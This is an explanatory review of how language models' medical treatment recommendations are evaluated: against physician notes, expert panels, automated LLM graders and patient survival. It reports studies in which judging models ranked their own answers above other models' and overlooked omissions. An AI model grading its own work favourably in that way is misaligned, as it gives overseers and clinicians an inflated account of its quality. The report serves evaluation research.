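When nobody knows which treatment is better (equipoise), competent physicians can choose differently without any of them being wrong. This is sometimes true of the choice between more fluid and earlier vasopressors in sepsis. Adjudicating such a case to a single answer would count the other defensible choices as mistakes, so it is fairer to score a model against the full range of expert answers.

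Physicians also sometimes seem to disagree when they have chosen different but equivalent treatments. In *Systematic culture of central catheters and infections related to catheters*, experts choosing antibiotics for newborns had a kappa of 0.396 on the choice of drugs. Kappa was higher, at 0.557, on whether the chosen drugs would work against the microbe the laboratory eventually found.

A separate group of physicians had labelled HealthBench's questions, which allows a rough comparison of missing information with equipoise. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where neither problem applied. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that evaluators should fill in missing context, although these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

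Equipoise may still matter for treatment. The graders only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion, and two physicians who would prescribe different drugs can agree that an answer was honest about the uncertainty. When physicians have to choose a treatment themselves, they can differ very widely. In a 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different options per case out of 14 to 16.

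Researchers can partly separate the causes by showing physicians the same case twice to measure inconsistency, then adding the missing test result to see how much disagreement disappears. The remaining disagreement may reflect equipoise or a mistake that many physicians share.

### Scoring against the spread of expert answers

Script concordance testing is an established way to test medical students and doctors on questions with no single right answer. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build these tests. Each item describes a patient and a diagnosis or action under consideration, then adds a new finding. The test-taker rates, usually from −2 to +2, how much the finding weakens or strengthens the case for that diagnosis or action.

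Gourabathina and colleagues reproduce a test item about a 66-year-old man with chronic lung disease and heart failure who becomes short of breath the night after a hip replacement. The test-taker imagines considering a blood culture and then hearing coarse crackles in both lungs, and judges whether the crackles make the culture more appropriate, less appropriate or neither.

A panel of experts answers the same items, and the usual scoring rule gives partial credit for minority views:

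credit = (experts who chose that answer) ÷ (experts who chose the most popular answer)

Suppose that, of ten experts, five say the crackles change nothing, three choose +1 and two choose −1. An answer of 0 then earns 1 point, +1 earns 0.6, −1 earns 0.4 and anything else earns nothing. A model therefore loses fewer points for agreeing with a minority of the experts than for giving an answer none of them chose. This rule works well when experts disagree because the evidence doesn't clearly favour one option, but it also rewards errors. If two experts misunderstood the question, anyone who repeated their mistake would still earn credit.

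*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* applied this method to language models, using 750 questions on diagnosis and management from ten sets of exams. It compared their results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that, in the paper's published version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, at 67.8%. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

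Models trained to reason at length chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to identify when a new finding should change nothing. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The test can still reveal overconfidence that a question with one correct answer would miss.

### Why agreement cannot show that a model is better

Suppose a physician chooses the best treatment in 80% of cases, and researchers score models by how often they match that physician. A model that always chooses the best treatment would score 80%, while one that copies all the physician's choices, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Agreement with physicians therefore cannot show that a model is better than the physicians it is compared with, and past a certain point a model's score falls as its choices improve.

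Elangovan and colleagues calculate how disagreement among experts affects their scores when the standard is a majority vote. If each expert has probability p of siding with the majority, an expert's expected score is p. An expert with a p of 0.9 has a 99% chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 cases. With a p of 0.6, the chance falls to about 1 in 60,000. On yes-or-no questions, an expert with a p of 0.5 has the same expected score as a coin toss.

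Elangovan and colleagues' evidence comes from diagnosis, using chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. In spotting devices such as tubes, three other radiologists scored 0.98 out of 1 where the original five agreed, and two leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the five had split three to two, the three radiologists scored 0.72 and the models averaged about 0.76. The models appeared to outperform the radiologists only where the labels were least reliable. The researchers recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement, which would suit treatment studies equally well.

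One reply to the ceiling argument is to compare the model with the consensus of many physicians. If five physicians each choose the better of two options 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 94% of the time. A perfect model would match that majority in 94% of cases and a sixth physician would match it in about 77%, so the comparison could show that the model is better than a typical physician. But physicians' mistakes are often not independent. Those who learned from the same outdated guideline will make the same mistake, and a model that avoids it will score lower.

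Using a panel of specialists as the standard further raises the level of performance a study can measure. Before their experiment began, Sivaraman and colleagues had five sepsis experts rate every treatment option for every case. A model can score higher than ordinary critical care physicians against such ratings, just as leading models scored higher than generalists against the NOHARM panel's ratings. But researchers can't use those ratings to show that a model is better than the panel, and the antibiotic study suggests that specialists may disagree a good deal among themselves.

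The scoring rule also has to be fair to both the model and the physicians. Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that a model scored 89% on management cases where physicians scored 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician allenlimd objects that the rubric favoured long lists because it added up points for 22 items without penalising excessive or wrong tests.

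Only patient outcomes could show that a model's advice is better than the best physicians' own, because every other standard depends on what physicians think. Sivaraman and colleagues also used the recorded outcomes of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis to compare their model with the clinicians who had treated them. This required estimating how the patients would have fared under treatments they never received.

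## How is a model's plan compared with a physician's note?

Hospitals hold millions of notes, so researchers can compare a model's plans with physicians' decisions without recruiting a panel. The resulting concordance score depends heavily on what the researchers count as a match and how accurately the notes record the physicians' decisions.

### Hiding the physician's plan

Researchers first split the note at the point of decision. They give the model the history, the examination findings and any results available by then, and use the physician's plan as the reference answer. If part of that plan remains in the text given to the model, the model can copy it instead of working it out, a problem known as leakage.

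Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested software for meetings where a breast cancer team agrees on treatment (*Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*). Members of a hospital team in Hull, England, re-enacted their discussions of six earlier cases. A language model separated each case description from the treatment plan, and the models that wrote recommendations received only the description.

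Ordinary notes are harder to split into sections because physicians don't always keep to the headings. *MedSlice* (2025) reports that three earlier tools located the assessment and plan with F1 scores of 0.16 to 0.63, where 1 means that a tool marked the whole section and nothing else. Parts of the plan also appear elsewhere in the note. The drug list may already include the new drug, and the opening line may read "here to start insulin". Researchers therefore need to check the time of each entry as well as its heading. They also have to decide whether to give the model the physician's diagnosis. Without it, the model can lose points on treatment just because it made a different diagnosis.

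Written vignettes can also give away the answer, so Bergamaschi and colleagues had a language model check each one for hints and regenerated any that failed, up to five times.

Wherever the note is cut before the model sees it, the leakage from hindsight remains. Physicians usually write the note after they have decided, and they tend to record the findings that support the decision. A physician who has stopped a blood pressure drug because of dizziness will probably record the patient's standing blood pressure and leave out much else. The model then gets a tidier case than the physician faced, which raises its score.

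### Counting the matches

Researchers split the model's plan and the physician's plan into single actions, then pair the actions across the two plans. In an invented example, the physician's note for a 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes lists four actions: increase his metformin, start a statin, repeat the HbA1c test (a measure of average blood sugar) in three months, and refer him for an eye examination.

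The model lists nine actions. It recommends atorvastatin 40 mg, the same repeat test and the same eye examination. It adds a urine test for kidney damage, a foot examination, liver tests, home blood pressure readings, a flu vaccine and help to stop smoking. If atorvastatin counts as "a statin", the plans share three actions:

coverage = shared actions ÷ physician's actions = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

precision = shared actions ÷ model's actions = 3 ÷ 9 = 33%

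Many papers call coverage "recall". The F1 score combines the two figures by dividing twice the number of shared actions by the total number of actions in both lists, here 6 ÷ 13, or 46%. All three figures change if the grader takes a different view of the statin:

| "Start a statin" and "atorvastatin 40 mg" | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 75% | 33% | 46% |
| Half match | 63% | 28% | 38% |
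| No match | 50% | 22% | 31% |

A full match seems fair here, because atorvastatin is a statin and the physician named no dose. If the note had specified a moderate-intensity statin, atorvastatin 40 mg would not be a full match, since American guidelines class that dose as high-intensity. In their study of specialists' e-consultation replies, Wu and colleagues gave grading models a similar pair, "moderate intensity statin" and atorvastatin 20 mg, as an example of a match. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) told its grader to ignore dose and frequency unless they changed the type of action, and to choose "mismatch" when unsure. The dose rule suits the question of whether to prescribe a statin at all, but it would work poorly for insulin, where the decision is often entirely about the dose.

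Physicians can check whether an automated grader has matched items correctly. *Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used such a grader to match lists of the information that specialists want from a referring doctor. Comparing treatment plans poses the same matching problem. Physicians rated 94.1% of the grader's matches as full, 4.6% as partial and 1.3% as wrong. The partial matches tended to differ in detail, such as "all imaging results" where the specialist had asked for an MRI scan.

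Coverage also rises with length. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 model covered 92.2% of the experts' items, but its lists were 2.58 times as long as theirs. When the researchers kept only as many of its top-ranked items as the expert had listed, its coverage fell to 60.4%. Kimi K2's coverage fell less, from 78.2% to 69.5%, which put it ahead of o3. A study that reports coverage without limiting length may therefore rank models by how much they write.

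Precision corrects for length, but it penalises every extra action, however sensible. In the breast cancer study, precision was only 0.27 to 0.44, yet experts judged 47% to 78% of the extra interventions appropriate. Six cases are too few to give those percentages much weight, but low precision clearly can't be read as an error rate. Neither measure reflects how important each action is. In the diabetes example, the model's plan left out the metformin increase, the one change aimed at the patient's blood sugar, and its score fell no more than if it had left out the eye examination.

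Dhiman and colleagues also tried a fixed list of 66 possible interventions, which avoids matching free text. For each case, the models answered "yes", "no" or "not enough information" to every item. When "not enough information" was counted as "no", ChatGPT-5.2 reached 80.8% accuracy because most of the correct answers were "no", but its kappa was 0.03 and it covered only 14% of the team's interventions. Counting the same answers as "yes" raised coverage to 91%. Researchers who set such rules after seeing the results could pick the one that gives the score they prefer.

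### What notes omit and distort

Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared what the teams said with what the interns wrote down. The interns left out 28.3% of the major points, meaning those whose absence could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge, and recorded another 4.1% wrongly. On one round, a clinician wanted to remove a urinary drain because of the infection risk, but the intern wrote that the catheter and drain were to stay in. A model that advised removal would have agreed with the clinician but been marked wrong if its plan were scored against the note.

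Interns' accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, so a model's score could depend on who wrote the note. Physicians who write their own notes may do better, but their notes have gaps too. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 American primary care visits with the notes, and only 26 notes included an action plan for every issue they listed.

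Physicians often leave routine advice out of the record. One study in the review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found that records captured 31% of smoking advice and 29% of alcohol counselling, compared with 83% of blood pressure measurements. These omissions bias the comparison against the model, because its measured precision falls when it recommends something the physician did but didn't record. If the man with diabetes had received unrecorded advice to stop smoking, the true figures would be 80% coverage and 44% precision.

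**Options considered and rejected.** The physician may have considered the urine test and put it off until the next visit without recording this in the note. The test then counts as an extra and lowers the model's precision. If researchers ask a panel whether the extras were sensible, the bias favours the model instead, because the panel may mistake a deliberate decision for an oversight. A note that does mention a rejected option can lead to a different error. Careless splitting of the note into actions can reduce "discussed insulin, patient declined" to "insulin", and a model that recommends insulin then gets credit for a match.

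In the ward-round study, the notes omitted 40.6% of minor points, a category that included reasoning clinicians had spoken aloud. When a note leaves out the physician's reasons, the comparison mostly favours the model. A model that chooses the right drug for the wrong reason gets full credit, and when the plans differ, no one can tell from the note why the physician chose differently.

Physicians often paste the previous visit's plan into today's note. If the copied text stays in the part of the note given to the model, it can reveal treatments that the physician is continuing, which raises the model's score. If it stays in the answer key, the model's coverage falls when it omits outdated actions.

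**Billing language.** A billing line in the text given to the model may name a procedure and so reveal the answer. In the answer key, a sentence about time spent on counselling may look like an action that no model would propose, which lowers coverage. *MedSlice*'s rules for marking the plan exclude billing statements, plans copied forward from earlier notes, and stock phrases about the patient's understanding.

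Comparing a model's plan with a physician's note can penalize the model for lacking facts that the physician learned at the bedside. For example, a model may lose points for recommending fluid when the physician can see that the patient already has too much, even though the model was never given that information. E-consultations largely avoid this bias because the specialists also work from the chart without seeing the patient. Even so, one of the physicians who rated the Stanford replies noticed that some specialists had looked at the electrocardiogram themselves or considered the patient's insurance.

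These biases can raise or lower a score, so researchers can't correct it by adding a few points. They can instead build the answer key from a recording of the visit. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, did this after auditing 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations. Every note had material discrepancies with its transcript, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The audit's standard was stricter than ordinary practice, since a good short note leaves things out on purpose. A recording also omits whatever the physician thought but didn't say.

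### Automated graders

Matching thousands of plans by hand takes too long, so researchers often use a language model instead. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on 40 e-consultations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written a reply to each request. Three internists judged by majority vote that 20 of its replies agreed with the specialist's and 20 did not.

In the "decompose-then-verify" method, a model splits the AI reply into claims and checks whether the specialist's answer supports each one. The replies contained an average of 24.9 claims. The specialist's answer supported 41.0% of them, failed to support 10.1% and did not address 48.9%. A reply passed if at least 80% of its claims had support. This percentage presumably excluded the unaddressed claims, since hardly any reply could have passed otherwise. In the simpler method, a single model reads both answers in full and decides whether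 they agree.

The single judge agreed with the physicians' majority more closely than decompose-then-verify did. DeepSeek R1, the best of the four models tried as the single judge, had an F1 score of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.73 and 0.40 for decompose-then-verify. With 20 concordant and 20 discordant replies, these scores imply that DeepSeek R1 judged 35 of the 40 correctly and that all five errors were discordant replies it labelled concordant.

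The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a drug, usually decided their judgement, whereas decompose-then-verify weighted every claim equally. The method also split only the AI's reply into claims, so it missed any recommendation that the specialist made and the model left out. In the terms of the diabetes example, it measured something like precision and ignored coverage.

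The study describes the single judge's agreement as comparable to that among physicians, quoting kappas of 0.69 to 0.90 for the physicians. Those figures compare each physician with a majority that includes the physician's own vote. Between pairs of physicians, kappa was only 0.34 to 0.59, while DeepSeek R1's kappa with individual physicians was 0.55 to 0.65, so the judge looks better in this fairer comparison. But with only 40 cases, the kappa of 0.75 has a wide margin of error (0.47 to 0.90), and choosing the best of four judges on the same cases overstates the winner's agreement with physicians.

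### Calibrating Google's grader

Bergamaschi and colleagues built a grader that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare plans with BMJ Best Practice instead of a note, though the matching problem is the same. The grader first summarises the key actions in the reference and in the plan and lists the differences. It then grades the plan on the study's four-point scale, from 4 (adherent) to 1 (major deviation).

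To calibrate the grader, physicians reviewed AI plans for 200 vignettes. They saw the grade that an early version of the grader had given each plan, and either confirmed or corrected it. The researchers then revised the grader's instructions to fit the physicians' grades. The final version gave the same grade as the physician on 178 of the 200 plans (89%) and came within one grade on 192.

The grader was also consistent. When the researchers ran it again on the same plans, 197 of the 200 grades stayed the same. Padding the plans to more than twice their length without changing the actions altered only 4% of grades. These results don't show that the grades are correct, since the grader could be repeating the same mistakes.

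The 89% agreement between Google's grader and physicians is high partly because physicians gave 158 of the 200 plans the top grade of 4. A grader that gave every plan a 4 would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to about 0.67. Such gaps are common. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judging models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Of the 42 plans that physicians graded below 4, Google's grader gave 13 the top grade. It caught the only major deviation among the 200 plans, but one case can't show how often it would catch a dangerous plan.

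The researchers also measured agreement on the same 200 plans that they had used to revise the instructions. Under those instructions, starting thyroid hormone before the confirmatory results counts as a minor deviation, and the AI plan for the librarian with suspected hypothyroidism included exactly that step. New plans will contain problems that the instructions don't cover, so agreement on them would probably be lower. The calibration set contained only AI-written plans, although the researchers later used the grader to score physicians' plans too.

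### Shared blind spots

Calibration against physicians can't reveal an error that the grader and the physicians both miss. The risk is greater when the grader and the graded model come from the same family, because they often have similar training data and the same gaps in knowledge (*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, 2026). Google used Gemini models to write the vignettes, the plans and the grades. For example, a plan might omit a safety check that Gemini models tend to leave out, and the extraction step might have dropped the same check from the reference. If the grader approves the plan and a physician who sees that approval confirms it, the calibration counts the error as an agreement.

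Models also seem to rank their own answers too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight showed this bias, and giving them a scoring rubric did not remove it. However, they had no note or guideline to compare the answers with, and a fixed answer key probably leaves less room for bias.

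Grading models often miss omissions, even when they come from a different family than the model they grade. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, one correct and one a faulty copy. The judges scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two methods that did this still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. Comparing a plan with a short list of the physician's actions is easier, which is a good reason to split the physician's plan into separate actions as well as the model's.

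A grader can also reach the physician's verdict for a different reason. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied answers to patients' questions that both a clinician and a judging model had called incomplete. The two fully agreed about what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model wanted one about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Agreement on 178 of 200 grades could therefore include many cases where the reasons differed.

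Researchers can make calibration stricter. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians rated responses without seeing the grader's labels or knowing which model had written them. A second grader from another model family rescored the responses, and the researchers assembled an additional test set with more examples of the behaviour the grader was meant to detect. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for a similar test of their own grader, using plans by both physicians and models and a much larger number of severe errors.

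## What does it show when the model and the note disagree?

A model's plan and a physician's note can disagree for at least four reasons. Suppose a woman with burning on urination has a video visit. The model recommends a urine culture, which identifies the bacteria and the drugs that kill them, but the physician's note lists only an antibiotic. The physician may have been wrong to skip the culture if the patient has had several infections this year, because the bacteria may now resist the usual drug. The model may have been wrong to recommend it if it misinterpreted "I get these a lot" as several infections a year when she meant one every few years. If her history is borderline, both plans may be acceptable. Or the physician may have ordered the culture without recording it in the note.

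A concordance rate counts all of these as mismatches. Researchers need further evidence to tell whether the model or the note was right, and the main studies differ in what evidence they added and how reliable it is.

### Why concordance rates range from 27% to 99%

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients, is the best-known early system for which hospitals offered concordance as evidence. In 2018, oncologists in Bangalore reported that its advice matched that of their tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on treatment, in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. They calculated that figure after the board had reconsidered only the cases where the two differed, which could raise concordance but not lower it.

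Physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained Watson, so the 93% largely measured how much oncologists in two cities agreed. It did not show that patients would do better on Watson's advice. Later that year, the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

More recent agreement rates depend heavily on what counts as a match, as studies of two American telehealth services show. The first, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues' *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025), examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic. Patients answered about 25 questions from software made by K Health. The software, which is not a language model, learned from telehealth records and applies rules based on guidelines. It proposed diagnoses, prescriptions,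 tests and referrals, and a physician then saw the patient by video. A visit counted as concordant only if the physician and the software agreed on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and any referral. They agreed on all of these in 262 visits, or 56.8%.

The second study reported that treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of visits. Doctronic, a company whose prescribing pilot is covered in a later section, uses more than 100 language-model agents to interview patients by text and write a SOAP note. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared these notes with clinicians' notes from 500 consecutive urgent care visits. OpenAI's GPT-4, used as an automated grader, judged the two plans compatible in 496 visits, allowing for minor differences. It also scored how similar an impression of the case a clinician would get from the two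 notes, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10. The 99.2% figure therefore means that the plans rarely conflicted, but they may still have contained different treatments.

Doctronic's clinicians also received the AI's note before each visit and could use it to write their own, so some of the agreement may come from clinicians copying its text or following its advice. All eight authors belonged to the company's research group. Human judges checked the grader on a random sample of paired notes, but the study describes no physician review of the treatment plans in the 496 pairs the grader passed. If the grader tends to pass discordant plans, as the best single judge tested by Wu and colleagues did, it would inflate Doctronic's agreement rate.

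### Asking other physicians which plan was better

Zeltzer and colleagues had four experienced physicians judge the plans. For each case, two of them independently spent about 20 minutes reading the patient's answers, the transcript of the video visit and both sets of decisions. They rated each set optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their ratings were more than one level apart, a third physician joined them to discuss the case, though each could keep a separate score. The physicians reviewed all 199 discordant visits and a random 85 of the concordant ones, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

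The adjudicators rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians' decisions. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored the AI and the physician equally in 67.9% of visits, the AI higher in 20.8% and the physician higher in 11.3%. If nearly all the unequal scores came from visits where the two disagreed, the adjudicators preferred the AI in about 48% of those visits, preferred the physician in 26%, and rated them equally in the other 26%. A disagreement with this software was therefore poor evidence that the physician had erred. In about 5% of all visits, the adjudicators rated both the AI and the physician inadequate or worse.

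They also gave reasons for 111 discordant cases where the AI, the physician or both had done badly. Where the AI did better, the physician had most often left out a test or treated without one, such as by not ordering a urine culture for repeated infections. Other physicians prescribed antibiotics for viral infections or overlooked a warning sign, such as eye pain in someone who wears contact lenses. Where the physician did better, the AI had often sent patients to an emergency department unnecessarily, including a young, healthy patient with COVID-19. Some patients also told the physician something different from what they had typed, and physicians could see some conditions on video, such as thrush in the mouth.

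The AI's lead came mostly from visits for urinary symptoms, which made up only a fifth of all visits but accounted for roughly two-thirds of its net lead. The AI scored higher in 40.8% of these visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were much closer, at 15.9% and 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms they were equal. The overall result may therefore depend a good deal on how strictly the adjudicators applied guidelines on testing urine before treatment.

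Dinerstein (2025), in *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, objects that the study included only visits where the AI was confident. The software withheld its recommendations when it had low confidence about whether a patient needed emergency care, which removed 133 of the 639 visits with complete records. Excluding those visits is fair when testing the software as the clinic used it, since it gave almost no advice in them. But physicians had to treat those patients too, so the comparison doesn't show how the AI would perform across a physician's whole caseload.

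Dinerstein also points out that the adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI, because its output had a distinctive structure. This is a more serious weakness. Rewriting both sets of recommendations in one format would have hidden most of the clues to their source. K Health funded the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. The judgements were often close, with 114 of the 199 discordant visits needing a third adjudicator. The study reports a kappa of 0.756 between adjudicators, but this describes their final scores, after they had discussed the hardest cases, so their independent agreement was probably lower.

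Nobody knows whether the treating physicians saw the AI's advice, because they had to scroll down to find it. If a physician read the advice and rejected it, the disagreement is an override and may reflect something learned during the visit. If the physician never saw it, the two opinions were independent. Zeltzer and colleagues consider their result a conservative estimate of how much the AI could improve care, since the interface did little to draw physicians' attention to the advice. That assumes physicians would have adopted the better suggestions, but the generalists studied by Wu and colleagues left many appropriate ones out of their plans.

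One bias probably worked against the AI. It made its recommendations before the video visit, but the adjudicators read the whole transcript, so they could mark it down for missing facts that the patient had not yet mentioned.

Doctronic's study offers the clearest evidence that some disagreements come from the note itself, though the researchers reviewed only diagnoses in this way, not treatment. A physician examined 97 visits where the grader had found that the main diagnoses differed. In 36 of them, the diagnoses were the same but the clinician had recorded a vaguer term, such as "viral infection" where the AI had written "viral pharyngitis". Of the other 61, the physician judged the AI's note better in 35 and the clinician's in nine, and could not decide in 17. In the abstract, the researchers describe the diagnoses in all the remaining cases as equivalent, including the 17 undecided ones.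 The physician was the only reviewer and could tell which notes were the AI's.

### Comparing patients' survival

Survival seems a better way to judge these disagreements than another physician's opinion. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of 13,614 Koreans diagnosed with the most common primary liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave each patient's recorded details and the guidelines in force at diagnosis to ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and asked each model for the single best treatment. The recommendation matched the treatment the patient received in 31.1%, 32.7% and 26.8% of cases, respectively.

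The researchers then compared survival between patients whose treatment had matched and those whose treatment had not. They used the hazard ratio, which here divides the death rate among matched patients by the rate among mismatched ones. A ratio below 1 means that matched patients survived longer. The results for ChatGPT 4o, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients, depended on the stage of the cancer:

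| Stage | Patients | Treatment matched | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 4,064 | 28.1% | 0.74 |
| B (intermediate) | 5,265 | 39.5% | 1.01 |
| C (advanced) | 4,285 | 23.7% | 1.65 |

No patient was treated on a model's advice, and matched and mismatched patients differed in ways that affect survival whatever the treatment (confounding). The results therefore don't establish that ChatGPT's advice would prolong life in early cancer and shorten it in advanced cancer, although they appear to suggest it.

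In early cancer, ChatGPT usually recommended surgery to remove the tumour or, less often, ablation, which destroys it with heat. Physicians tended to avoid surgery when the liver was too weak to tolerate it, so a match often meant that the patient was fit enough for an operation. Patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's recommendation had less albumin, a protein the liver makes, and fewer platelets, which suggests that their liver disease was worse. They would probably have died sooner than the matched patients even if physicians had chosen the best treatment for each of them.

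In advanced cancer, by contrast, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation tended to be sicker than those whose treatment didn't. ChatGPT mostly recommended drugs that act throughout the body, such as sorafenib, or supportive care, which relieves symptoms without attacking the cancer. Physicians often chose a treatment aimed at the liver instead when the patient's liver still worked well and the cancer had not spread far. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of matched patients and 23.7% of mismatched ones. When ChatGPT and the physician both chose supportive care, the patient was often close to death.

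Adjusting for recorded differences between patients moved the hazard ratio from 0.63 to 0.74 in early cancer and from 2.27 to 1.65 in advanced cancer. Both moved towards 1, as expected if the patients' condition explained part of the gap. Differences that the registry did not record, such as frailty or the tumour's position in the liver, could explain much of the rest. Among patients who received the same treatment, those for whom the model had recommended it did not consistently live longer than the group's average, and sometimes their survival was worse. This suggests that the original association had more to do with who received each treatment than with the quality of the advice.

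Yang and colleagues accept that differences between patients drive the associations, but suggest that the models could still help less experienced clinicians check early-stage plans against guidelines. That may be true, but the survival results only weakly support it. Specialists could test it directly by checking whether the models had applied the guidelines correctly.

Some of the mismatches were probably between two acceptable treatments. Guidelines recommend both surgery and ablation for early liver cancer, depending on the patient and the tumour. ChatGPT recommended surgery for 839 early-stage patients who had received ablation, and ablation for 37 who had undergone surgery. These cases make up 30% of its early-stage mismatches, and counting them all as matches would raise its early-stage concordance from 28% to about 50%. Some of these recommendations must have been real errors, but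 nobody can say how many without scans. Gemini more often made the opposite substitution, recommending ablation for 465 patients who had undergone surgery.

The way the researchers questioned the models may also have lowered concordance. They attached the patients' data as a spreadsheet and asked each model to fill in a treatment column. A model could have filled it in by applying a few rules to every patient. ChatGPT had 2,079 matches in intermediate cancer, which is also its total number of matches on chemoembolization, a treatment that delivers chemotherapy to the tumour and blocks its blood supply. It may have recommended little else at that stage.

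The registry recorded the treatment each patient received, not what the physician first recommended. A patient who refused surgery therefore appears as a disagreement between physician and model. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing models' recommendations with a tumour board's. It reports "substantial concordance" for 100 patients at one centre, though the rate of agreement varied markedly between models.

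### Are the extra tests waste?

Models have long recommended more care than physicians do. In an early test, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, read emergency department notes and decided whether patients needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. It recommended the action in most cases. On a sample that reflected the department's usual mix of patients, its accuracy was on average 24 percentage points lower than a trainee physician's. Telling it to recommend an action only "if absolutely required" barely helped. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but newer models still tend to recommend extra care.

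A study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026 measured the cost of this tendency. Researchers gave models 200 outpatient and emergency notes from MTSamples, a public collection, and asked for a plan for each patient. Other language models extracted the orders from these plans and the physicians' own, and the researchers priced the orders at 2026 Medicare rates. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), plans from 20 general-purpose models cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. The study also tested four systems built for medicine, and their plans were no more conservative, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

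Extra tests and extra specialist referrals each accounted for about half of the gap. Tests cost $176 per visit in the models' plans and $71 in the physicians'. However, physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, so they spent an average of about $212 on tests in the visits where they ordered any. The models therefore differed from physicians mainly in whether they ordered tests at all. Depending on the model, they added tests in 45% to 79% of the visits where the physician had ordered none.

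One reason to call these tests wasteful is that the most common additions were routine panels, such as blood counts and metabolic, cholesterol and thyroid tests, which models often proposed without a specific reason. Telling the models to consider cost reduced the bill but did not close the gap. The researchers compare the pattern to defensive medicine, in which physicians order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

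Unneeded tests can also harm patients. Laboratories usually define the normal range so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. A comprehensive metabolic panel has 14 measurements. If they varied independently, a healthy person would have a 51% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The real figure is lower because some measurements rise and fall together, but many healthy people would still face repeat tests and worry.

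The reply is that physicians omit care that patients need, so their notes are a poor baseline for measuring waste. The cost study partly supports this. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans were in line with guidelines and included orders the physician had missed. Because that figure counts whole plans, a plan with one justified test and six unnecessary ones could be counted. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the extra $217 per visit guidelines would support.

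The Cedars-Sinai study provides better evidence of omission because physician adjudicators judged individual cases. Among the 111 cases with recorded reasons, missing tests or unjustified treatment without testing explained 22.8% of the differences when the physician was at fault, compared with 3.3% when the AI was. The adjudicators also found that physicians sometimes ordered tests they shouldn't have, such as throat cultures for patients with few signs of a bacterial infection. But the adjudicators relied on guidelines and knew which recommendations came from the AI.

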